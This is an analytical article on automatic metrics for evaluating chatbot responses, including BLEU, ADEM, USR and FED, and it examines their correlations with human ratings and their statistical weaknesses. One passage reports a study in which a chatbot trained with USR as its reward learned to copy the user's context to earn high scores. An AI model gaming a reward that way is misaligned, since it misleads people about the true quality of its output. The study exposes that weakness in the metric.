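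Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the responses from 1 to 5. The researchers measured each volunteer's agreement with the others using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They excluded two volunteers with a kappa below 0.2, and the median kappa was about 0.55. When they split the raters into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the highest correlation a metric could reach with the human ratings is therefore about 0.99, so disagreement among raters cannot explain the metrics' low correlations.

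All the metrics compared a response with a single reference. BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 count shared word sequences of up to one, two, three or four words. METEOR also matches synonyms, related word forms and paraphrases, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The other three use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. Embedding average compares the mean embeddings of the two texts, and greedy matching pairs each word with its closest counterpart. Vector extrema keeps the most extreme value in each position, which gives common words less weight.

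| Metric | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
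| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

These are pooled turn-level correlations over 100 responses. At that sample size, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.20 to be significant at the 5% level. On Twitter, BLEU-2's correlation was well above this threshold, and those of two embedding metrics were just above it. BLEU-4, which dialogue researchers often used, scored only four responses above one billionth. Its Spearman correlation still nearly matched BLEU-2's because a smoothing constant, which prevents scores of exactly zero, let shorter matches affect the ranking.

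In one Twitter conversation, someone asked how many people a stadium could hold and got an answer. The reference response was a thank-you for the information. Human raters liked a differently worded thank-you, but BLEU-1 and the embedding metrics scored it poorly.

BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter depended on a formatting artefact. Every utterance in the 2016 data began with a speaker marker, and these markers produced matching word pairs unrelated to the content. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) removed the markers and recomputed the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. BLEU-2's Pearson correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.08, and none of the recomputed correlations was significant.

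### What the Ubuntu result could and could not show

Word-overlap metrics work in translation because a sentence has a fairly small set of good translations, so a good one will probably share words with the reference. Researchers who used BLEU for dialogue assumed that good responses would also share words with the reference. The Ubuntu data did not support that assumption. Liu and colleagues suggested that the correct responses contained technical terms that the models rarely produced, and that the range of possible responses may have been wider than on Twitter.

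The embedding metrics still sometimes showed clear differences between models. On Ubuntu, HRED scored 0.580 on the embedding-average metric and a simpler neural network scored 0.130, each with a margin of error of 0.003. But the metric's correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu was slightly negative, so the large gap was not good evidence that HRED's responses were better. Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use a metric on a new task until they have compared it with human judgments on that task.

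The sample was too small to show that the correlations were zero. With 100 independent responses, a study has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.28 or higher, and it would miss a correlation of 0.2 about half the time. METEOR's Pearson correlation of 0.14 on Ubuntu has a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.33. Since the responses shared only 20 contexts, the real uncertainty was probably greater. The study is good evidence against a strong turn-level correlation with one reference, but it doesn't rule out a weak correlation. It also didn't test the metrics with multiple references. When Gupta and colleagues later did, METEOR, ROUGE-L and vector extrema had the highest correlations.

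In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), Gao, Galley and Li also objected to the level of the analysis. They pointed out that BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, and that metrics had trouble with single sentences even in translation. They cited an earlier dialogue study, *deltaBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015), which compared pairs of systems on batches of responses. Across batches, it correlated the difference between two systems' average human ratings with the difference between their metric scores. With one response per batch, the Spearman correlation was about 0.1. With 100, it was 0.26 for BLEU with a single reference and 0.48 for deltaBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses many references and weights them by human ratings.

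Larger batches average out noise, as the formulas for metrics X and Y above imply. But the batches came from only seven systems, including a random baseline and five variants of the same translation system, so they were limited evidence of how either metric would rank new systems. The 2016 study did not answer that question either, because it reported correlations only for single responses.

### How ADEM learned to score a response

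Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM to predict the rating that a person would give a response. They collected 4,104 responses to 1,026 Twitter contexts. The responses came from TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder, HRED and crowd workers, who wrote new responses separate from the references. Other crowd workers rated the overall quality of the responses from 1 to 5. The researchers obtained only one rating per response so that a fixed budget would cover as many responses as possible. They used 2,872 responses for training, 616 for choosing settings and 616 for testing, and no test context appeared in training.

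ADEM first converts the context, the reference and the system's response into three vectors, $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{s}$. A recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time, produces them. The researchers had already trained this network to predict the next utterance in a conversation. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbf{c}\cdot M\mathbf{s} \;+\; \mathbf{r}\cdot N\mathbf{s} \;-\; \alpha\right)$$

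The first term measures how well the response matches the context, and the second measures how well it matches the reference. The matrices $M$ and $N$ determine which features of the vectors count towards a match, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the result on the 1-to-5 scale. Training adjusted $M$ and $N$ to reduce the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the human ratings. Unlike BLEU, ADEM could give a high score to a response that shared no words with the reference.

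On the 616 test responses, ADEM had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 and a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings. The corresponding correlations for BLEU-2 were 0.12 and 0.05. The 95% interval for ADEM's Pearson correlation is about 0.37 to 0.50, so sampling error does not explain its advantage over BLEU-2. The ADEM paper received an Outstanding Paper award at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2017 meeting, according to a McGill University publication list.

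### A system-level correlation of 0.954 from four systems

Lowe and colleagues also averaged the scores for each source of responses and reported a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.954, with a p-value of 0.046. They concluded that ADEM agreed well with human ratings of both individual responses and systems. Later dialogue studies, including those by Gupta and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues, also reported correlations at both levels.

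The system-level correlation was calculated from four points, one of which was the human writers. With four points and normally distributed scores, the Pearson correlation of a metric unrelated to the human ratings is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The two-sided p-value is therefore one minus the correlation's absolute value, so a correlation below 0.95 would not have been significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for ADEM's correlation, calculated with Fisher's transformation, runs from −0.09 to 0.999.

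The small number of systems also weakened the case against the older metrics. BLEU-4's system-level correlation was −0.54, with an interval from −0.99 to 0.88, so four systems were too few to show whether it ranked dialogue systems well or badly. Lowe and colleagues took such correlations to mean that word-overlap metrics were completely deficient for evaluating dialogue.

ADEM had also been trained on responses from all four sources. To test it on an unfamiliar system, Lowe and colleagues retrained it four times, each time leaving out one source and testing only on that source's responses. The Pearson correlations were 0.20 for TF-IDF, 0.03 for the Dual Encoder and 0.15 for both HRED and the human writers, an average of 0.13. The researchers regarded only the Dual Encoder result as a failure.

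These within-system correlations are not directly comparable with the pooled 0.44, which differences between systems help raise. Some of the drop may therefore not be due to the system being new. Still, the correlation relevant to finding a new chatbot's better responses is closer to 0.13 than to 0.44.

A bias toward short responses may have improved ADEM's results on its own test set. People tend to rate short responses higher because they are often generic and fit many contexts, and early versions of ADEM did well by scoring them higher too. Lowe and colleagues adjusted the training sample to counter this, but one of ADEM's creators later wrote on the website ML Retrospectives that the adjustment probably didn't remove the bias entirely. The crowd workers who wrote the human responses had low pay and kept their responses as short as possible. Raters gave these responses the highest average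 score, so scoring short responses higher would also have improved ADEM's system-level correlation.

### Reversed sentences and a reply that almost always won

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested ADEM on Twitter conversations whose original responses had average human ratings of at least 4 out of 5. ADEM scored these responses 2.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The researchers then altered the responses and scored them again.

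Reversing the word order left the average score at 2.75, and jumbling the words lowered it only to 2.73. The reversed version scored higher than the original 49% of the time. Removing punctuation raised the score in 64% of cases. Repeating the context back as the response, which is usually a poor reply, scored 3.03 on average. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the original response in 87% of conversations.

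The researchers also searched a database of 470,000 Twitter responses for the ones ADEM scored highest for a given context. An exhaustive search raised the average ADEM score to 3.93. People gave 250 of the top-scoring responses an average rating of 1.9.

Sai and colleagues traced part of the problem to ADEM's scoring function. For a fixed context and reference, the score is a linear function of the response vector, so a response whose vector lies halfway between two others must score halfway between them. The response vectors also pointed in similar directions, which kept the scores close together. Lowe and colleagues had offered another explanation for the lack of extreme scores. Squared error penalises wrong extreme predictions heavily, so training favours scores near the average.

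A narrow range of scores doesn't by itself lower a correlation, because moving every score proportionally closer to the mean leaves the correlation unchanged. The reversed sentences and the stock reply are stronger evidence against ADEM because they show that it could miss obvious differences in quality. Its test set was unlikely to reveal this because three of the four sources supplied responses written by people. Scrambled sentences would therefore have been rare, and a metric could predict the ratings fairly well without using word order.

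### Ratings from other datasets

ADEM's test set contained new contexts, but the platform, response sources and method of collecting ratings were the same as in training. According to the retrospective, the team had also run a preliminary test on the Twitter and Ubuntu ratings from 2016, and ADEM's scores did not correlate with them at all. The team had expected this for Ubuntu but not for Twitter. They attributed it to differences in data collection and to the use of students instead of crowd workers as raters, and left the result out of the ADEM paper. The retrospective calls the result a red flag that the team should have investigated and reported.

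The project's ethics policy prevented Lowe and colleagues from releasing the original ratings to other researchers. They did release the trained model, and Yeh and colleagues included ADEM in their 2021 comparison of 23 metrics. Its turn-level correlations were as follows. USR and GRADE are later metrics whose creators collected their own human ratings, and DSTC6 is a set of rated responses to Twitter conversations.

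| Ratings | Responses | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM's own test set | 616 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 300 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| USR, Persona-Chat | 240 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| GRADE, ConvAI2 | 600 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| GRADE, DailyDialog | 300 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| GRADE, EmpatheticDialogue | 300 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| DSTC6 | 40,000 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The 95% interval for ADEM's Pearson correlation with human ratings on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about interesting facts, runs from about −0.17 to 0.05. This is far below the interval for ADEM's own test set, so the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error. Yeh and colleagues warned that training on rated responses can make a metric specific to the topics and response models in its training data.

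On the same Topical-Chat responses, ADEM had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.70, but this was not significant with so few systems. Its system-level Pearson correlation was only 0.20.

ADEM did best on DSTC6, a dataset drawn from Twitter, as was ADEM's training data. ADEM's Pearson correlation of 0.15 with human ratings there was statistically significant, but METEOR, one of the word-overlap metrics from the 2016 study, reached 0.31 on the same responses.

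## USR, which reported a perfect system ranking

ADEM needed thousands of rated responses for training and a human-written reference for every response it scored. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) proposed USR ("unsupervised and reference-free"), a metric that needs no reference and whose main components learn from conversations without quality ratings. They tested it on two datasets and reported turn-level correlations with human ratings of 0.42 and 0.48, and a system-level correlation of 1.0 on both.

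### Ratings of 660 responses

The responses continue 60 contexts from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about interesting facts, and 60 from PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays an assigned character.

Every Topical-Chat context has six responses: the original reply, a new reply that a person wrote for the study, and four from a single neural network run with different decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next word. One setting, argmax decoding, always takes the most likely word. The other three use nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to *p*, set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A higher *p* gives more varied text. PersonaChat contexts have five responses: the original reply, a new human reply and one from each of three models. The researchers dropped a fourth PersonaChat model because of possible data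 leakage.

Six dialogue researchers rated the responses, with three rating each one. They judged whether a response was understandable (0 or 1), natural (1 to 3), a valid continuation of the context (1 to 3) and interesting (1 to 3), and whether it used the fact or persona that came with the context (0 or 1). They also rated its overall quality (1 to 5). Before the main round, each rater tried the instructions on 30 responses, and the group discussed and revised the instructions.

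Two raters' overall scores correlated at 0.72 on Topical-Chat and 0.66 on PersonaChat. With three raters per response, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the maximum correlation between a metric and the raters' mean score is about 0.94 and 0.92, respectively.

| Topical-Chat source | Average overall quality | PersonaChat source | Average overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human reply | 4.80 | New human reply | 4.80 |
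| Argmax decoding | 2.76 | Sequence-to-sequence network | 3.47 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.3 | 2.40 | KV-MemNN, a memory network | 3.25 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.7 | 2.39 | Language model | 2.98 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.5 | 2.29 | | |

The table omits the original replies because the researchers left them out of the correlations. Word-overlap metrics use the original reply as their reference, so each original reply would have matched itself perfectly. That leaves 300 responses from five "systems" on Topical-Chat and 240 responses from four on PersonaChat.

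### From masked words to an overall score

USR starts from RoBERTa, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Mehri and Eskenazi first trained RoBERTa further on conversations from the dataset. To score a response, they put it after its context, hide one word of the response at a time and record the probability that the model gives to the true word. The masked-word score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

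$$\text{masked-word score} = \sum_{i=1}^{|r|} \ln P(w_i \mid \text{context and the other words of the response})$$

A three-word response whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores −4.6. The paper prints the sum with a minus sign, but the score can measure naturalness only if more likely responses score higher. Because the score is a sum, long responses tend to score lower. A ten-word response whose words each have a probability of 0.5 scores −6.9, although each word is at least as predictable as any in the shorter response.

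The second component is a retrieval model. Mehri and Eskenazi trained the same network to tell the true next reply in a conversation from a reply picked at random, and its score is the probability that the reply is the true one. One version takes the conversation and the fact as input, and the other takes only the fact. They expected this score to penalise dull replies as well as irrelevant ones. A reply such as "I agree" appears in training both as a true reply and as a random one, so the model should learn to give it a probability near 0.5.

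A regression then combines these scores into one number. The researchers fitted it to the human ratings so that it predicts a response's overall quality from its five specific ratings. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the raters' overall ratings, which the researchers took as evidence that the five qualities covered everything important. The instructions may have raised this correlation, since they told raters to judge overall quality in light of their five earlier answers. USR uses the same regression but replaces each of the five human ratings with an automatic score.

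Human ratings enter USR at the last step. The researchers used them to fit the regression weights and to choose the inputs, picking the component that correlated best with the ratings of each quality. On PersonaChat, four of the five inputs are the same retrieval score. USR had far less supervision than ADEM, but the researchers tested it on ratings they had also used in building it.

### Turn-level results and a mix-up of labels

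The paper's main tables give USR a turn-level Spearman correlation with overall quality of 0.419 on Topical-Chat and 0.469 on PersonaChat. The appendix labels these same numbers as Pearson correlations and gives Spearman correlations of 0.422 and 0.412. The appendix is probably right. Its labels agree with the main tables for the five specific qualities, and its figures for METEOR on Topical-Chat match those Yeh and colleagues later recomputed, a Pearson correlation of 0.336 and a Spearman correlation of 0.391. Correcting the main tables would barely change USR's Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat but would lower it from 0.47 to 0.41 on PersonaChat.

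The abstract's figure of 0.48 for PersonaChat matches the 0.481 of USR's retrieval score that uses both the conversation and the persona, not either of the full metric's correlations. That score did better alone than the full metric. The same mistake seems to have occurred at the system level, where the text gives USR a Pearson correlation of 0.82 on PersonaChat, but the appendix lists 0.82 for the retrieval score and 0.81 for USR.

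The table below shows how well some of the 17 metrics correlate with human ratings of overall quality, using the appendix's labels. F-1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the response. BERTScore matches each word in the response to the closest word in the reference, using embeddings from a language model that comes in two sizes.

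| Metric | Topical-Chat: turn, Pearson | System, Spearman | System, Pearson | PersonaChat: turn, Pearson | System, Spearman | System, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore, base | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore, large | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
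| USR masked-word score | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.08 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| USR retrieval, conversation and fact | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| USR retrieval, fact only | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| USR | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

USR's turn-level lead over METEOR is clear on PersonaChat but less certain on Topical-Chat. Williams' test depends on how strongly the two metrics correlate with each other, which the paper doesn't report. If that correlation is 0.4, *t* is 3.4 on PersonaChat but only 1.4 on Topical-Chat, which is not significant.

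USR's turn-level correlation also depended on which quality the raters judged. On PersonaChat, it had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with ratings of how well a response continued the context, but only 0.03 with ratings of how interesting it was. According to the researchers, the first correlation is high because poor PersonaChat responses mostly fail by ignoring the context or the persona, which the retrieval model detects.

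### What one swap costs

The system-level Spearman correlations in the table repeat a few round values because there are so few systems. If a metric ranks all the systems correctly except for one pair of neighbours, the rank differences are 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 2. With five systems and with four, the formula then gives

$$1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24} = 0.9, \qquad 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8$$

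Without ties, no value between these and 1.0 is possible. On Topical-Chat, nine of the 16 other metrics scored 0.9, so each was one swap away from USR's perfect ranking.

The appendix makes it possible to work out which swap it was, because it also gives system-level correlations with specific qualities, and the raters ranked the decoding settings differently for some of these. For seven of the nine metrics, including METEOR, ROUGE-L and both versions of BERTScore, the correlation was 0.9 with overall quality, 0.7 with understandability and 0.9 with continuing the context. Only one order of the five systems fits all three values: the human writer, argmax, then nucleus sampling with *p* at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. These metrics therefore scored the model lower the more randomly it chose its words. They differed from the human ranking, and from USR, only in the order of the last two settings, which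 the raters gave averages of 2.29 and 2.39.

That difference of 0.10 could easily be noise. If the scores of a system's 60 responses have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of its average is 1/√60, or 0.13. The difference between the 0.3 and 0.7 settings is even smaller. Each has 180 ratings, so if their averages round to 2.40 and 2.39, their totals differ by only one or two points. If one rater had given two responses from the lower-rated setting a point more, the two settings might have swapped places in the human ranking, which would have lowered USR's correlation to 0.9.

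Mehri and Eskenazi used the four settings to get responses of varying quality for people to rate. They had not tuned the sampling and did not intend a serious comparison of decoding methods. Their approach was reasonable for collecting turn-level data, but it produced three systems of almost the same quality, and the system-level correlation gives the order of those three as much weight as any other part of the ranking.

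The PersonaChat models are further apart, but there are only four of them, which makes the system-level correlations unstable. The two sizes of BERTScore had turn-level correlations of 0.17 and 0.15 but system-level Spearman correlations of 0.8 and 0.0. The researchers also wrote that USR outperformed all other metrics at the system level with p < 0.01, but on PersonaChat it tied with F-1 and with its own retrieval component. A metric that ranked at random would order four systems perfectly one time in 24.

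The appendix gives the same PersonaChat system-level correlations for all six qualities, which cannot be correct. Raters found KV-MemNN's responses more interesting than the sequence-to-sequence network's but gave them lower overall ratings, so no metric could rank the systems perfectly on both qualities. Only the overall-quality correlations are usable, and the 2021 rerun described below supports the one for USR.

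### How much the human writer contributes

In both datasets the new human replies averaged 4.80, and no model reached 3.5. This gap largely determines the system-level Pearson correlation. A rule that scored every human reply 1 and every model reply 0 could not rank the models. Yet from the averages above, its correlation would be 0.99 on Topical-Chat, higher than any of the 17 metrics, and 0.97 on PersonaChat, where only F-1 did better.

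The same gap raises the pooled turn-level correlation. On Topical-Chat, one fifth of the 300 responses come from the human writer, and the model responses average 2.46. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all 300 human scores, the rule's turn-level Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{(4.80-2.46)\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8}}{\sigma} = \frac{0.936}{\sigma}$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, $\sigma$ cannot exceed 2, so the correlation is at least 0.47. With a more likely $\sigma$ of 1.4, it would be 0.67. A rule based only on who wrote the reply would therefore have a higher correlation than USR's 0.42. On PersonaChat, its correlation would exceed USR's 0.47 if $\sigma$ were below about 1.45.

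Distinguishing good human replies from weak machine ones is a real achievement for USR, which scores the text without information about who wrote it. But a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to compare machine responses with each other, and neither the pooled correlation nor the system-level one separately measures how well USR does that. Mehri and Eskenazi made a similar objection to an earlier metric that learned to separate human from generated replies, because it assumes that every human reply is perfect and that no generated reply is.

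The people who wrote the new replies may also have had an advantage. Their replies scored higher than the original ones, which averaged 4.25 on Topical-Chat and 4.36 on PersonaChat. The researchers suggest that the new writers had the rating task in mind, while the original speakers cared more about the conversation as a whole.

### A perfect score for counting shared words

F-1 is the clearest example in the PersonaChat results of how system-level correlations can mislead. It ranked the four systems perfectly, and its system-level Pearson correlation was 0.996, well above USR's 0.81. By those figures alone, F-1 would be the best metric in the study.

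Its turn-level correlation on the same data was 0.14, and a meaningless response can get a high F-1 score. Earlier researchers had shown this for PersonaChat, and Mehri and Eskenazi built a similar example for Topical-Chat. They answered every context with the same string of the ten most frequent tokens in Topical-Chat, which are a full stop, a comma and eight short words such as "the", "that" and "of". This string scored 25.6 on F-1, while the neural network from Topical-Chat's creators scored 22.0. Almost any English reference contains several of these tokens, so the string matches references even though it is unrelated to the conversation.

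None of the four PersonaChat systems produced strings like that, so the system-level correlation could not reveal the weakness. F-1 was also less successful on Topical-Chat, where its system-level correlations were about 0.6. USR is the better metric on the turn-level evidence, which rests on 240 responses, although the system-level evidence on PersonaChat would favour F-1.

### A rerun and a new set of ratings

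In their 2021 comparison, Yeh and colleagues ran the version of USR trained on Topical-Chat on the same responses and ratings again. Its system-level Spearman correlation was 0.9 on Topical-Chat and 1.0 on PersonaChat. The 0.9 means that one pair of neighbouring systems was in the wrong order. RUBER and QuestEval did better, scoring 1.0 on both datasets. RUBER is an older metric that combines a comparison with the reference and a score for how well the response fits the context, and QuestEval is a metric for generated text in general.

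*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for USR because it tests the metric on newly collected ratings. Crowd workers gave three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, to each of 600 responses to contexts from DailyDialog, 600 from Empathetic Dialogues and 800 from PersonaChat. The researchers retrained USR on each dataset and let its retrieval model read several earlier turns instead of only the last one. USR's turn-level Spearman correlations were 0.56, 0.57 and 0.59, at or near the highest among the scores tested.

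These correlations are higher than those in the original study, but the systems differed more in quality. The researchers included a deliberately undertrained network, whose DailyDialog responses averaged 0.73 out of 2, while the human replies averaged 1.78. A wide spread between systems raises a pooled correlation, as including the human writer does in the USR data. The extra context also helped, since the retrieval model's correlation on the researchers' data fell to 0.40 when they limited it to one turn.

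The same study also found a serious weakness. The researchers trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning with a metric's score as the reward, to see which responses the metric rewards most. With USR as the reward, the chatbot learned to repeat the conversation back on PersonaChat, and on the other two datasets it learned to fill a stock sentence with words from the context. The researchers then scored plain copies of the context.

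| Dataset | USR score of human replies | USR score of copied context |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 7.90 | 9.43 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 7.61 | 9.62 |
| PersonaChat | 7.51 | 8.93 |

Copying raises the masked-word score because a hidden word is easy to guess when the same sentence appears a few lines above. It also tends to raise the retrieval score, since a copy is always on topic. A chatbot that repeated its users' messages would therefore rank above a human writer. As with ADEM and scrambled sentences, the original test could not reveal this error because it included no system that behaved that way.

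### Advice on using the metric

Mehri and Eskenazi recommend using USR only alongside human evaluation, and for development work such as choosing between versions of a model or tuning its settings. They say researchers should not use it to claim that one method is better than another. They also warn that it may not work for chatbots that select existing replies instead of writing new ones, especially if the chatbot resembles USR's own retrieval model. Such a chatbot would pick the replies that USR scores highest, whether or not people like them.

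This advice is more cautious than a system-level correlation of 1.0 might suggest, but the study offers only limited support even for using USR in tuning. Tuning often involves choosing between decoding settings, and on Topical-Chat USR scored argmax highest, as the raters did. But so did METEOR and at least six other metrics, and the remaining settings were too close in quality to show whether USR could order them reliably.

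Two years later, Mehri and Eskenazi helped write *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which repeats that automatic metrics should supplement human evaluation and not replace it. The report also questions whether correlation with human ratings is a sufficient test, since the ratings can be unreliable and a single coefficient doesn't show where a metric and the raters differ. One alternative it suggests is to have people rank several responses to the same context and check whether the metric ranks them in the same order. The USR data would allow a version of this test, since it has four or five rated responses to each context. Leaving out the human replies would show how well USR compares machine responses with one another.

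## FED, which rated the same conversations by turn and as wholes

The USR ratings cover single replies to fixed contexts, so they don't show whether good replies add up to a good conversation. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, published the same year, the same two researchers asked people to rate individual responses and then the whole conversation that contained them (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020). They named both the dataset and a metric they tested on it FED, for "fine-grained evaluation of dialog".

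### Three rated responses in each of 124 conversations

The conversations came from Google. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter neural network trained on social media conversations. They released transcripts of people chatting with Meena, with each other, and with Mitsuku, an older chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for human-like chatbots five times. Mehri and Eskenazi used 40 conversations with Meena, 44 with Mitsuku and 40 between people, counting one person in each pair as the "system".

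Five crowd workers rated each conversation without knowing which system took part. They first judged three of the system's responses, in order, each on eight qualities, such as relevance, interest and fluency, and on overall quality from 1 to 5. Then they read the whole conversation and judged it on ten other qualities, such as coherence, topic depth and likeability, and again on overall quality from 1 to 5. This produced ratings of 372 responses and 124 conversations.

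Mehri and Eskenazi then removed outliers. For each question, they dropped the rating furthest from the mean of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away. This removed a rating whenever the five raters were not unanimous, because the standard deviation is a kind of average distance from the mean, and the furthest rating is always more than half that distance away. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 became four 4s, which no longer showed any disagreement.

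The FED paper reported an agreement of 0.82 for the overall ratings of responses and 0.83 for those of conversations, but described the calculation in two ways. In one description, each rating was correlated with the mean of all the ratings for the same question, including itself. In the other, that rating was left out of the mean. With four ratings per question, the first method would give a correlation of 0.5 even if the raters were unrelated. The reported agreement on whether responses were understandable was only 0.52.

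Under the model of rater error used earlier, an agreement of 0.83 implies that two raters correlate at about 0.59 if the mean includes the rater's own score and 0.76 if it doesn't. The ceiling for a metric would be about 0.92 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The dropped ratings make both ceilings somewhat too high, but disagreement among raters is still unlikely to explain metric correlations below 0.5.

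### Meena beat people on responses and lost on conversations

The two sets of overall ratings put the systems in different orders.

| System | Average rating of its responses | Average rating of its conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | 3.81 | 3.10 |
| Meena | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| Human | 3.85 | 4.60 |

Meena's responses also had the highest average ratings on all eight specific qualities, and the human responses scored below Mitsuku's on five of them, including relevance. In the ratings of whole conversations, humans came first on all ten qualities and Mitsuku last. Someone who saw only the response ratings would conclude that Meena was a better conversation partner than a person, and that a person was about as good as Mitsuku.

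The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If ratings vary by about one point within each system, the standard error of the difference between Meena and the human partners is about 0.13 for responses and 0.22 for conversations. The actual differences are 0.34 and 0.49, each more than twice its standard error. The same workers gave both sets of ratings, so a change of raters can't explain the reversal either.

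Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a weaker response can sometimes lead to a better conversation. In their ratings of specific qualities, on scales from 1 to 3, Meena trailed the human partners by 0.50 on topic depth, 0.42 on diversity and 0.36 on likeability, but by only 0.06 on coherence. A rater can hardly judge a conversation's depth or diversity from three separate responses.

*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a FED conversation in which a chatbot says that it eats only kebabs, that their meat powers its machinery, and that it wants to be the user's friend. Most of its replies answer the user's questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the conversation 0.8 for coherence but 0.2 for topic depth and 0.4 overall.

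Repetition may also have counted against Meena. An early version repeated itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations. Adiwardana and colleagues added a rule that removed most of this repetition, but Mehri and Eskenazi don't say which version their conversations came from.

The reversal may also have come from the choice of which responses to rate. Mehri and Eskenazi wrote in one place that they selected the three responses by hand and in another that they sampled them at random. The conversations average about 13 utterances, roughly half of them from the system, so the workers rated a little under half of each system's responses. Random sampling would add noise without favouring any system, but selection by hand could introduce a bias, for example if the researchers tended to pick Meena's more striking remarks.

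Adiwardana and colleagues had collected labels for every response, not just three per conversation, on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the context. Human responses made sense 97% of the time and were specific 75% of the time, an average of 86%. Meena's average was 79% and Mitsuku's was 56%. Humans, Meena and Mitsuku ranked in the same order in FED's ratings of whole conversations, so judging responses one at a time doesn't necessarily put Meena ahead of people.

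That strengthens the suspicion about selection but doesn't confirm it, because the two projects also used different questions and labelling methods. The people who chatted with Meena labelled its responses themselves, while five independent workers labelled each human response.

The users also behaved differently. The volunteers in the human conversations knew they were talking to a person, whereas people sometimes say odd things to a chatbot to test its limits, as Adiwardana and colleagues point out. Raters of whole conversations read both sides, so cooperative users may have raised the human partners' ratings.

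Checking which of the two orders a metric reproduces would reveal little, because with only three systems, a metric unrelated to quality would match each order a sixth of the time. Mehri and Eskenazi did not report a system-level correlation. They argued that their metric should work for other chatbots because it worked across three very different systems, but three systems are limited evidence for that claim.

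### Scoring a response by the remarks it would prompt

The FED metric is based on the idea that users' next remarks reveal what they thought of a response. A user who finds a response interesting is more likely to answer "Wow! Very interesting" than "That's really boring". FED uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit, to estimate how likely each remark would be, so no real user has to reply.

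For each quality, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive remarks, $p_i$, and between one and four negative ones, $n_j$. With $c$ for the context and $r$ for the response, the score is

$$\text{score}(c,r)=\sum_i \ln P(p_i \mid c,r)\;-\;\sum_j \ln P(n_j \mid c,r)$$

In an invented example, a chatbot mentions that it once cycled across Mongolia, and DialoGPT gives the positive remark above a log-probability of −11 and the negative one −15. The score for interest is −11 − (−15) = 4. If the chatbot had replied "OK" and the log-probabilities had been −14 and −13, the score would have been −1. To score a whole conversation, the metric places the remarks after the conversation's last turn. The overall score is the average of the scores for each quality.

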